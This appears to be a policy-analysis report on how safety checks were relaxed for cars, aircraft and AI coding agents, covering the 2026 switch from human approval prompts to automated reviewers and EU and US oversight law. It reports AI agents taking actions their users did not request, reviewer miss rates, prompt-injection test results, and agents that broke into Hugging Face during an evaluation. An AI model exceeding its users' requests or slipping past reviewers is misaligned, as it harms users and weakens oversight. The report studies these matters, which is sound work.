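False alarms also played a part in this crash. To avoid unnecessary hard braking, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, which gave the operator time to take over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because of possible radar interference. It was relying more on operators while reducing their number. After the crash, Uber stopped suppressing emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25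 mph.

Uber had lost permission to test in Arizona by the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. Each car now had two operators and a camera that warned both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### One pilot awake on a long flight

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now carry extra crew so that pilots can rest. The manufacturers took the idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned research on whether it would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

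Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and the available sensors are slower and less accurate, especially when the incapacity is partial. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulator test, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

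AIN (2025) reported in June that EASA had accepted that more research and new cockpit technology were needed before a pilot could be removed. The two-pilot rule remains in force. Aviation's procedure made that outcome more likely, because manufacturers had to show that removing a pilot would be safe before anyone could do it. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, and this counted against the proposal. A Tesla owner can't make the company show that a longer time limit on glances is safe before introducing it.

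Organized groups also defend the requirement for a second pilot. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation can't compensate for a missing pilot. Its members have jobs at stake, but they also know the work and have the resources to oppose a change. No comparable group has a direct interest in keeping a driver's reminders frequent, although victims' families and campaigners such as ETSC provide some of the same opposition.

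The case is weaker evidence of resistance to commercial pressure than it first appears, because Rutten and colleagues didn't expect economic benefits under the existing limits on pilots' working hours. A proposal that would save airlines a lot of money might have a better chance, even with the same gaps in its safety evidence.

### Which changes does it explain?

| Change | Evidence of commercial pressure | Main alternative | How well commercial pressure explains it |
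|---|---|---|---|
| Texting in some traffic, according to Musk (2025) | Direct: Musk said people wanted it | Belief that the car is safe enough | Well, if the software changed as he said |
| Uber drops the second operator (2017) | Direct: Uber wanted to run more test cars | A tablet that simplified the work | Well |
| Tesla forgoes eye tracking (before 2018) | An anonymous source, disputed by Musk | Doubts about the technology; confidence in automation | Partly |
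| Tesla's hidden setting (by 2023) | Inferred from Musk's earlier promise | Internal testing | Partly |
| Gaze largely replaces Tesla's wheel reminders (2024) | Musk presented it as a convenience | A better sensor | Partly |
| Hands-off driving in Europe (2025–26) | Documented requests from industry | Governments' own support; required cameras | Partly |
| Slower American crash reports (2025) | Tesla opposed the reporting duty | Deregulation | Partly |
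| Fewer OnStar calls from GM cars (2026) | Inferred from GM's interest in subscriptions | False alarms | Poorly, on present evidence |
| No American monitoring standard | Little on the public record | Slow rule-making and limited capacity | Poorly |
| Congress bans the interlock (1974) | Little sign that competition mattered | Public anger | Poorly |

Commercial pressure caused some of the loosening, but the public record doesn't establish that competition between makers did. Uber wanted to develop its system faster, and Musk wanted to give Tesla customers something they had asked for. Neither company is known to have acted because a rival had a laxer check. A race between makers remains plausible, and internal documents could still reveal one.

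The evidence about companies' reasons is also uneven. Musk talks about his reasons in public far more than other chief executives do, and the NTSB could question Uber because someone had died. A quieter company could relax a time limit for the same reasons and describe the change in its release notes as an improvement. Some of the changes in the "partly" and "poorly" rows may therefore belong higher up, though the two at the top are less likely to belong lower down.

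Commercial pressure seems to have had the most effect where a company could change the check on its own, without first showing that the change was safe. Tesla and Uber were in that position. Carmakers in Europe had to persuade governments, and over several years they got much of what they wanted in exchange for better monitoring. Aircraft manufacturers had to show that one pilot was as safe as two, and so far they have failed.

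## How has human approval of AI agents' actions changed?

Like Tesla, makers of AI agents can change a safety check with a software update. In 2026 they began to replace the most basic check, the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. At the start of the year, the main coding agents showed these prompts to the user. By December, a second AI model handled most of them by default in two well-known products.

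Coding agents have the fullest record because programmers adopted them early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in April 2026. The second survey was smaller, so the true rise may differ.

### Approving, permitting, reviewing and watching

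Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads files, edits two of them, runs the tests, and then needs to download a missing package from the internet. If the programmer approves each action, the agent stops before every edit and command. The programmer can instead give standing permission for a class of actions, such as running tests, so the agent no longer stops for those. A sandbox similarly lets the agent act freely within a confined space, such as one project folder with no internet access.

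With automated review, a separate model checks the proposed download. It allows actions that fit the request, blocks those that look dangerous, and passes only some cases to the programmer. The programmer can instead let the agent run, watch it, and interrupt when the work goes wrong.

People combine these methods. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also agree on a plan with the agent beforehand and review the finished code. Refusing an action at a prompt stops it before it happens, while an interruption usually comes after the agent has started. That is soon enough to fix a badly written function, but too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

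### The new defaults

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original settings of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as deliberately conservative. The agent asked for approval before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). OpenAI's Codex asked less often. According to OpenAI's documentation from early 2026, Codex worked in a sandbox with network access off, and a separate policy set when it had to stop and ask.

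| Date (2026) | Product | Default before | Default after | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Claude Code | User approves edits and commands | Unchanged; automated review becomes an option | Users can't leave a large task running; some switch off all checks |
| April | Codex | Free inside a sandbox; user approves actions outside it | Unchanged at launch; automated review becomes an option | Friction, tired reviewers and overly broad permissions |
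| About June | Cursor | Not described in the announcement | Automated review for new users | People stop reading repeated prompts |
| 14 August | Claude Code, individual and Team plans | User approves edits and commands | Automated review | Safer than typical users in Anthropic's tests; longer uninterrupted work |
| Late October | Most Claude apps, individual and Team plans | User approves each action | Automated review | The same testing, mostly of Claude Code |
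| By late November | Claude Code, all plans and cloud providers | User approves edits and commands | Automated review, with some exceptions | An extension of August's change, delayed so that administrators could review it |

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) announced the change at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported Claude Code's new default on the day it took effect.

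The August change removed a check for users who had carefully read every prompt, but it tightened oversight for others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off. About half of the people using Claude Code from a terminal had written standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to let nearly anything through. Automated review ignores the broadest of those permissions while it is on, so the new mode is stricter for users who had written them.

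However, Anthropic automatically switched only users who had never chosen a default, so it did not automatically move the people with the weakest checks. Most of the users it switched would have been approving actions one at a time. It sent some users who had chosen another setting a single prompt suggesting the new mode, and otherwise left them alone.

A few settings stayed strict or became stricter. Manual approval is still the default for organizations that have set up Claude Code to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, according to Anthropic's documentation from late November. When a program runs Claude Code with nobody present, it now starts in manual mode and refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged the approval in advance. Previously, some of these runs could start with automated review.

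According to the same documentation, automated review also comes with a nudge to the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, which is a less obvious loosening of oversight. In February, Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to make them. Of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

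### Sixty prompts an hour

The time needed to approve every action grows with the number of agents. Suppose an agent produces 60 approval prompts an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them would take 20 minutes of every hour. Ten such agents would require 200 minutes of review per hour, which is more than three people could do even if they did nothing else.

A reviewer could cope by reading faster, but fitting ten agents' prompts into an hour would leave only six seconds for each. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who approved every action took about eight seconds per prompt, even though the prompts were in plain language.

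The alternative is fewer approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated review reduced Codex's stops for human approval by a factor of about 200.

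| Illustrative arrangement | Prompts per agent per hour | Review time, one agent | Review time, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves everything | 60 | 20 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Sandbox removes 84 percent of prompts | 9.6 | 3.2 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Automated review removes all but 1 in 200 | 0.3 | 6 seconds | 1 minute |

The last row probably understates the saving, because OpenAI compared against a version of Codex that already had a sandbox. But the table leaves out the time needed to understand what the agent has been doing. At 0.3 prompts an hour, one appears about every three hours and twenty minutes, and by then the person may have forgotten the task and need more than twenty seconds to respond.

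It is also hard to predict from an agent's accuracy how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39 percent of one system's work but 30 percent of the other's.

### What an automated reviewer lets through

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains how the mode's reviewer worked at launch. The agent could read files and edit those inside the project without review, since programmers can easily undo such edits. Other actions went to a fast filter unless a built-in rule or a narrow standing permission covered them, and a slower model reviewed whatever the filter flagged. The agent received the reason for any block and could try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it had to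 stop and ask the user. The reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not influence its decisions.

The second look greatly reduced needless blocks but let more dangerous actions through, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second look cut that to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with the second look could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

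In March, Anthropic called the new mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone carefully approving every action. It also recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Five months later, the mode became the default for both groups. By then, Anthropic was comparing the reviewer with an average user clicking through prompts, who is much easier to beat than a user who checks carefully. The case for the new default therefore depends on how badly the average user reviews actions.

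### How badly do people review?

Anthropic's most quoted figure is the share of permission prompts that users accept, which it put at 93 percent in March and 97 percent in August. Users may be approving prompts without reading them, but the rate alone doesn't establish this, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it sees.

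Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual actions, which suggests that they engage more with plans. But people reject plans for many reasons, including preferring a different approach, so the gap doesn't show how many dangerous actions they approve.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Keeping the human prompt as well would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943, or 89.6 percent.

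The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, so the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session. They were also working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. People protecting their own work might read more carefully, though they would have to do far better to match the automated reviewer.

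Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. This fits the results of the controlled test but is weaker evidence, because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, a model graded them, and users had chosen their own mode.

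The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepted in August that automated review is better than constant approval prompts, because "confirmation fatigue is real". He was less comfortable with the 11 percent of dangerous commands that got through. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent that reads it.

All this evidence comes from coding. When Anthropic extended the new default to most of its apps in October, it said its testing had strengthened automated review across its products, but the data it published were for Claude Code. Many users of the other apps aren't programmers, and a mistaken email is harder to undo than a mistaken edit to a file.

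### What independent researchers found

Yan's experiment with the eight-second prompts tested people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How the assistant got permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts seen | Time spent |
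|---|---|---|---|
| User approved each action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model approved some and referred the rest | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User set standing rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

Referring a doubtful action to a person helps only if the person is willing to refuse it. In this experiment, the automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them.

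Standing rules did worst because participants mostly used them to defer decisions to a prompt, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" 81 percent of the time. Yan doesn't establish why they approved so many, but perhaps having set the rules made them feel protected.

Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but the two tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only eighteen prompts, and a lounge pass is easier to understand than a shell command. Yan's measure also counts some reasonable choices as failures. For example, 88 percent of the participants asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. They hadn't asked for the call, but many may have been glad of it.

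Surveys suggest that many developers know they don't read agents' permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers think the last one is probably too low.

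Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action this way, including 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. This is a problem because some actions leave no trace in the code. An agent that reads a password file and sends it somewhere can still produce a good bug fix.

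Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Warning people about the danger is evidently not enough to make them read prompts.

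Uninformative approval prompts are partly to blame for weak user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). A request to run a script by name looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't file them when a prompt prevents harm.

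### Have users stopped checking, or do they step in when it matters?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favourable account of what users are doing. It measured the share of Claude Code sessions in which the user lets every action go ahead automatically, and the share of turns that the user interrupts. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

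As users gain experience, they use automatic approval more and also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving each step.

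The fall in approvals is clear enough, but the rise in interruptions is harder to interpret. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing at a prompt, but once they switch the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat even if users paid no more attention than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the start.

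In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing context or correct the agent in 32 percent of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and because they already had enough help to go on alone in 7 percent. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65 percent chose a misunderstood task, 54 percent a poor approach, 51 percent changes beyond the request, and only 34 percent a risky or destructive command.

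So users do seem to supervise the direction of the work. This is real oversight, but it is a poor substitute for approval prompts in preventing a single harmful action. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with closer review of actions or more safeguards, and found none.

People also intervene mostly when they can see that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a visible check fail. When the code looked fine and passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and felt confident that they had done a good job. Many had stayed busy running general checks that could not have revealed the problem, so a count of their clicks or interruptions would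 have made them look like attentive supervisors.

Better data could separate the two accounts. The most useful figure would be the share of harmful actions that users stop before they take effect, measured for the same people as they gain experience. Anthropic could repeat its planted-command test in real projects, with users' consent, and have half of them approve each action while the others watch and interrupt. Vendors could publish how long people look at a prompt before approving it. Experienced users are being selective if they quickly approve requests to run tests but take longer over deletions, and have stopped reading if they spend the same half-second on both.

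Claude Code users on individual and Team plans switched to the new default in August, while most business customers on other plans switched later. Anthropic could therefore also compare how harmful actions changed in each group over those weeks, though the groups differ in other ways.

Anthropic argued from its February study that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The test results it published in August support that, at least for current approval prompts. But Anthropic sells a product that people use more freely when it interrupts them less, so independent measurements would be useful before anyone relies on this advice.

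Many organizations still supervise agents more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### Selling fewer interruptions

All three vendors advertise how rarely their agents now stop for approval. OpenAI cites a 200-fold reduction in stops. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted automated review produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but those customers chose to adopt it and may already have been more productive. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who calls the mode "far faster than permission prompts" but still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

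Cursor's comparison is the weakest. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7 percent of chats now include an interruption, whereas roughly 40 percent of actions were previously blocked for some enterprise customers. A chat can contain many actions, and the two figures cover different groups of customers, so the improvement could be larger or smaller than it looks.

Speed is thus an openly stated reason for these changes. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of agents can't halt every few minutes to wait for permission. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on its individual and Team plans for the extra computing that the reviewer uses, which removed a reason to avoid the new mode. However, the safety argument is better documented than it was for most of Tesla's changes. At or soon after launch, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures for what their reviewers miss.

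It is harder to show that the companies copied one another. They released much the same design within about three months of one another, two of them under the name Auto-review, and OpenAI published the code for its version. Cursor made automated review the default for new users about two months before Anthropic did. But all three had users who complained about approval prompts, and all had recently gained models good enough to judge an action with little compute, so they could have reached the same design independently. None has given a rival's default as its reason.

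AI developers compete openly on how well their automated reviewers work. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested with automated review, while 42 (5.83 percent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated review.

Most of that difference seems to come from the models rather than the reviewers. With Claude Code's permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. With Codex's checks off, attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19 percent of the time, so its reviewer evidently stopped many attacks when the checks were on. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version.

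## What does the law require of people who supervise AI agents?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor did not need a regulator's permission to change who approves an agent's actions. A European Union law will require human oversight of some AI systems, but not until December 2027. American laws on advanced AI mostly apply to the companies that develop the largest models, and leave the supervision of agents to whoever uses them.

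### The provider's duty and the deployer's

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and AI intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Cars are largely outside these duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle type approval.

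The European Commission's *Article 14* binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

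The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, meaning a person or organization that uses the system professionally. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

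Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications. The provider might build a stop button and a screen that shows the reasons for each recommendation. The bank would need a trained employee with the power to overrule the agent. Neither article limits how many applications that employee may handle in an hour.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act leaves a gap, because providers must specify oversight measures but deployers don't have to carry them out. The text also supports the reading that deployers do have to. They must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 leaves them free to organize their resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures. That wording seems to assume that deployers will implement the measures, but a court may have to decide which reading is correct.

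Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Article 14 relies on people being able to follow what a system is doing in real time and stop or reverse it. This is difficult when an agent acts quickly.

The Act also requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in the legislative history for why it names only this one. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's organization, which controls the overseer's workload and training. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests that awareness of the bias may not help much.

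### Is a general-purpose agent high-risk?

The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's existing definitions cover them, but the high-risk duties apply only to agents that themselves count as high-risk. The Commission describes this view as preliminary.

Whether an agent is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that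 such systems are high-risk, and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut.

| Hypothetical agent | Likely status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Sold only for writing software, and used to fix a bug | Not high-risk |
| Sold for any office task, with no exclusions | High-risk |
| Terms of service forbid screening job applicants, but the advertising shows it | High-risk |
| All materials clearly exclude high-risk uses | Not high-risk |
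| The same agent, after an employer sets it to rank job applicants | High-risk, and the employer takes on the provider's duties |

The last row follows from Article 25. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that, under this article, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The employer would then have to satisfy Article 14 for an agent it did not design. The original provider must normally help by supplying documentation and access for testing, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that this does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A provider can therefore use much the same exclusion to avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help a customer who takes them on.

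The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines on the EU AI Act, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. Adding an approval prompt therefore does not take an agent out of that category. A company also cannot avoid the classification by dividing the work among several agents. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft treats agents as a single system if their outputs feed into one decision.

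Article 14 probably would not cover coding agents such as Claude Code if their makers market them only for programming. It is more likely to cover a general office assistant. But the guidelines are not binding, even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How the start date moved

On 3 July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including the high-risk duties. They wanted time for "reasonable implementation" and further simplification (Euronews, 2025), and warned that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness. The Commission did not agree to a general delay at first (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*).

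Governments were also pressing for lighter rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a Polish proposal to consider delaying the rules and US government calls for the EU to do more to support innovation by technology companies.

Later in 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

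| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for delaying the Annex III duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun.

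Good evidence supports the official reason. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only the standard on quality management. Without standards, a provider has to guess what "effective" oversight means and risks a penalty if it guesses wrong.

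Commercial pressure probably also contributed to the delay. Companies openly asked for it, citing competitiveness, and got most of the time they wanted. But the missing standards would have been a problem even if no company had complained. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most members of the committee that writes the standards come from industry, but that doesn't show that companies slowed the work.

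Heise's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that seven chief executives demanded a radical simplification of digital rules during the negotiations in spring 2026. This later lobbying explains less about the timeline, because the negotiators had already agreed on it. The talks had stalled over AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, as IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports.

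The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a related duty. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, whereas now they must take measures to support that understanding. The stated reason for the change is the burden on companies, especially small ones.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only postponed the problem. Raposo objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, so supporters of strict oversight would draw a different lesson from the delay.

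As of December 2026, the Omnibus is law, but Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. Even once they do, systems already on the market will be exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors update agents every few weeks, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend on what regulators count as a significant change. Replacing human approval with automated review ought to count, since it changes how people oversee the system, but the Omnibus doesn't address that case.

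### What American law requires

No general federal law requires a person to supervise an AI agent. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. But the arrangement governs whether a company may release a model, and has little bearing on how a customer supervises an agent afterwards.

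Three states have passed laws on large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the developers' main duties under these laws.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers | Must anyone supervise an agent's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
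| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A developer's framework must also address the danger that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. But the definition covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent's deletion of a customer's database would fall far below that threshold.

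These laws could still affect supervision indirectly. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so it could enforce a promise in the framework to have people review agents' actions. That gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Illinois's auditors may be able to check whether developers keep such promises. Customers who approve an agent's actions have no duties under any of the three laws.

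### Pressure for stricter duties

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case concerns a developer's responsibility for its own agents during testing, so it may do little to clarify what the law requires of ordinary users. A large award could persuade developers to supervise tests more closely, but, like the Key Largo verdict, it might not make clear how they should do so.

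Two weeks later, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the proposal creates no legal duty yet.

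"Control" could also mean several things. A user who approves every command has control, and a user who lets an agent run all night and can switch it off in the morning has a weaker kind. Unless the compact specifies which kind it requires, vendors could accept the principle without changing any default settings.

### Does any of these duties measure attention?

None of these laws requires anyone to measure whether a human supervisor is paying attention. UN Regulation 171 requires a car to respond after the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no comparable limit and no minimum share of errors they must catch.

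Its most specific rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. As with Uber's original pair of operators, the second person adds another chance to catch a mistake, but having two confirmations doesn't show whether either person looked carefully.

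*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of enforcing Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and that a stop button exists. Researchers could instead have people oversee the system for a set time and count how many of its errors they catch. The checklist takes little effort, but a system can pass even if its overseers notice none of its errors. The experiment tests whether people catch errors, but it needs specialists, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and someone may have to repeat it after each update.

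*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking whether operators can take control, supervise the system and intervene when necessary. These checks are sensible, but they mainly establish what an operator could do. Few testers refused the planted commands in Anthropic's test, but the approval prompt could still have passed such a checklist because all of them were able to refuse.

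Copying driver monitoring directly would have drawbacks. A camera could confirm that a bank employee is looking at the screen, but not that the employee understands the loan application, and constant eye tracking at work would be intrusive. Planted errors would be a better measure because they test whether the supervisor catches mistakes, which most driver monitoring doesn't measure.

### Do oversight mandates help?

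Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. The policies therefore give false reassurance, Green argues, making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

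Green wrote about government algorithms, before today's agents existed, but the first objection fits the evidence on approval prompts well. The second is plausible for agents because a vendor can point out that the user clicked "allow". However, nobody has shown how often this lets vendors avoid responsibility.

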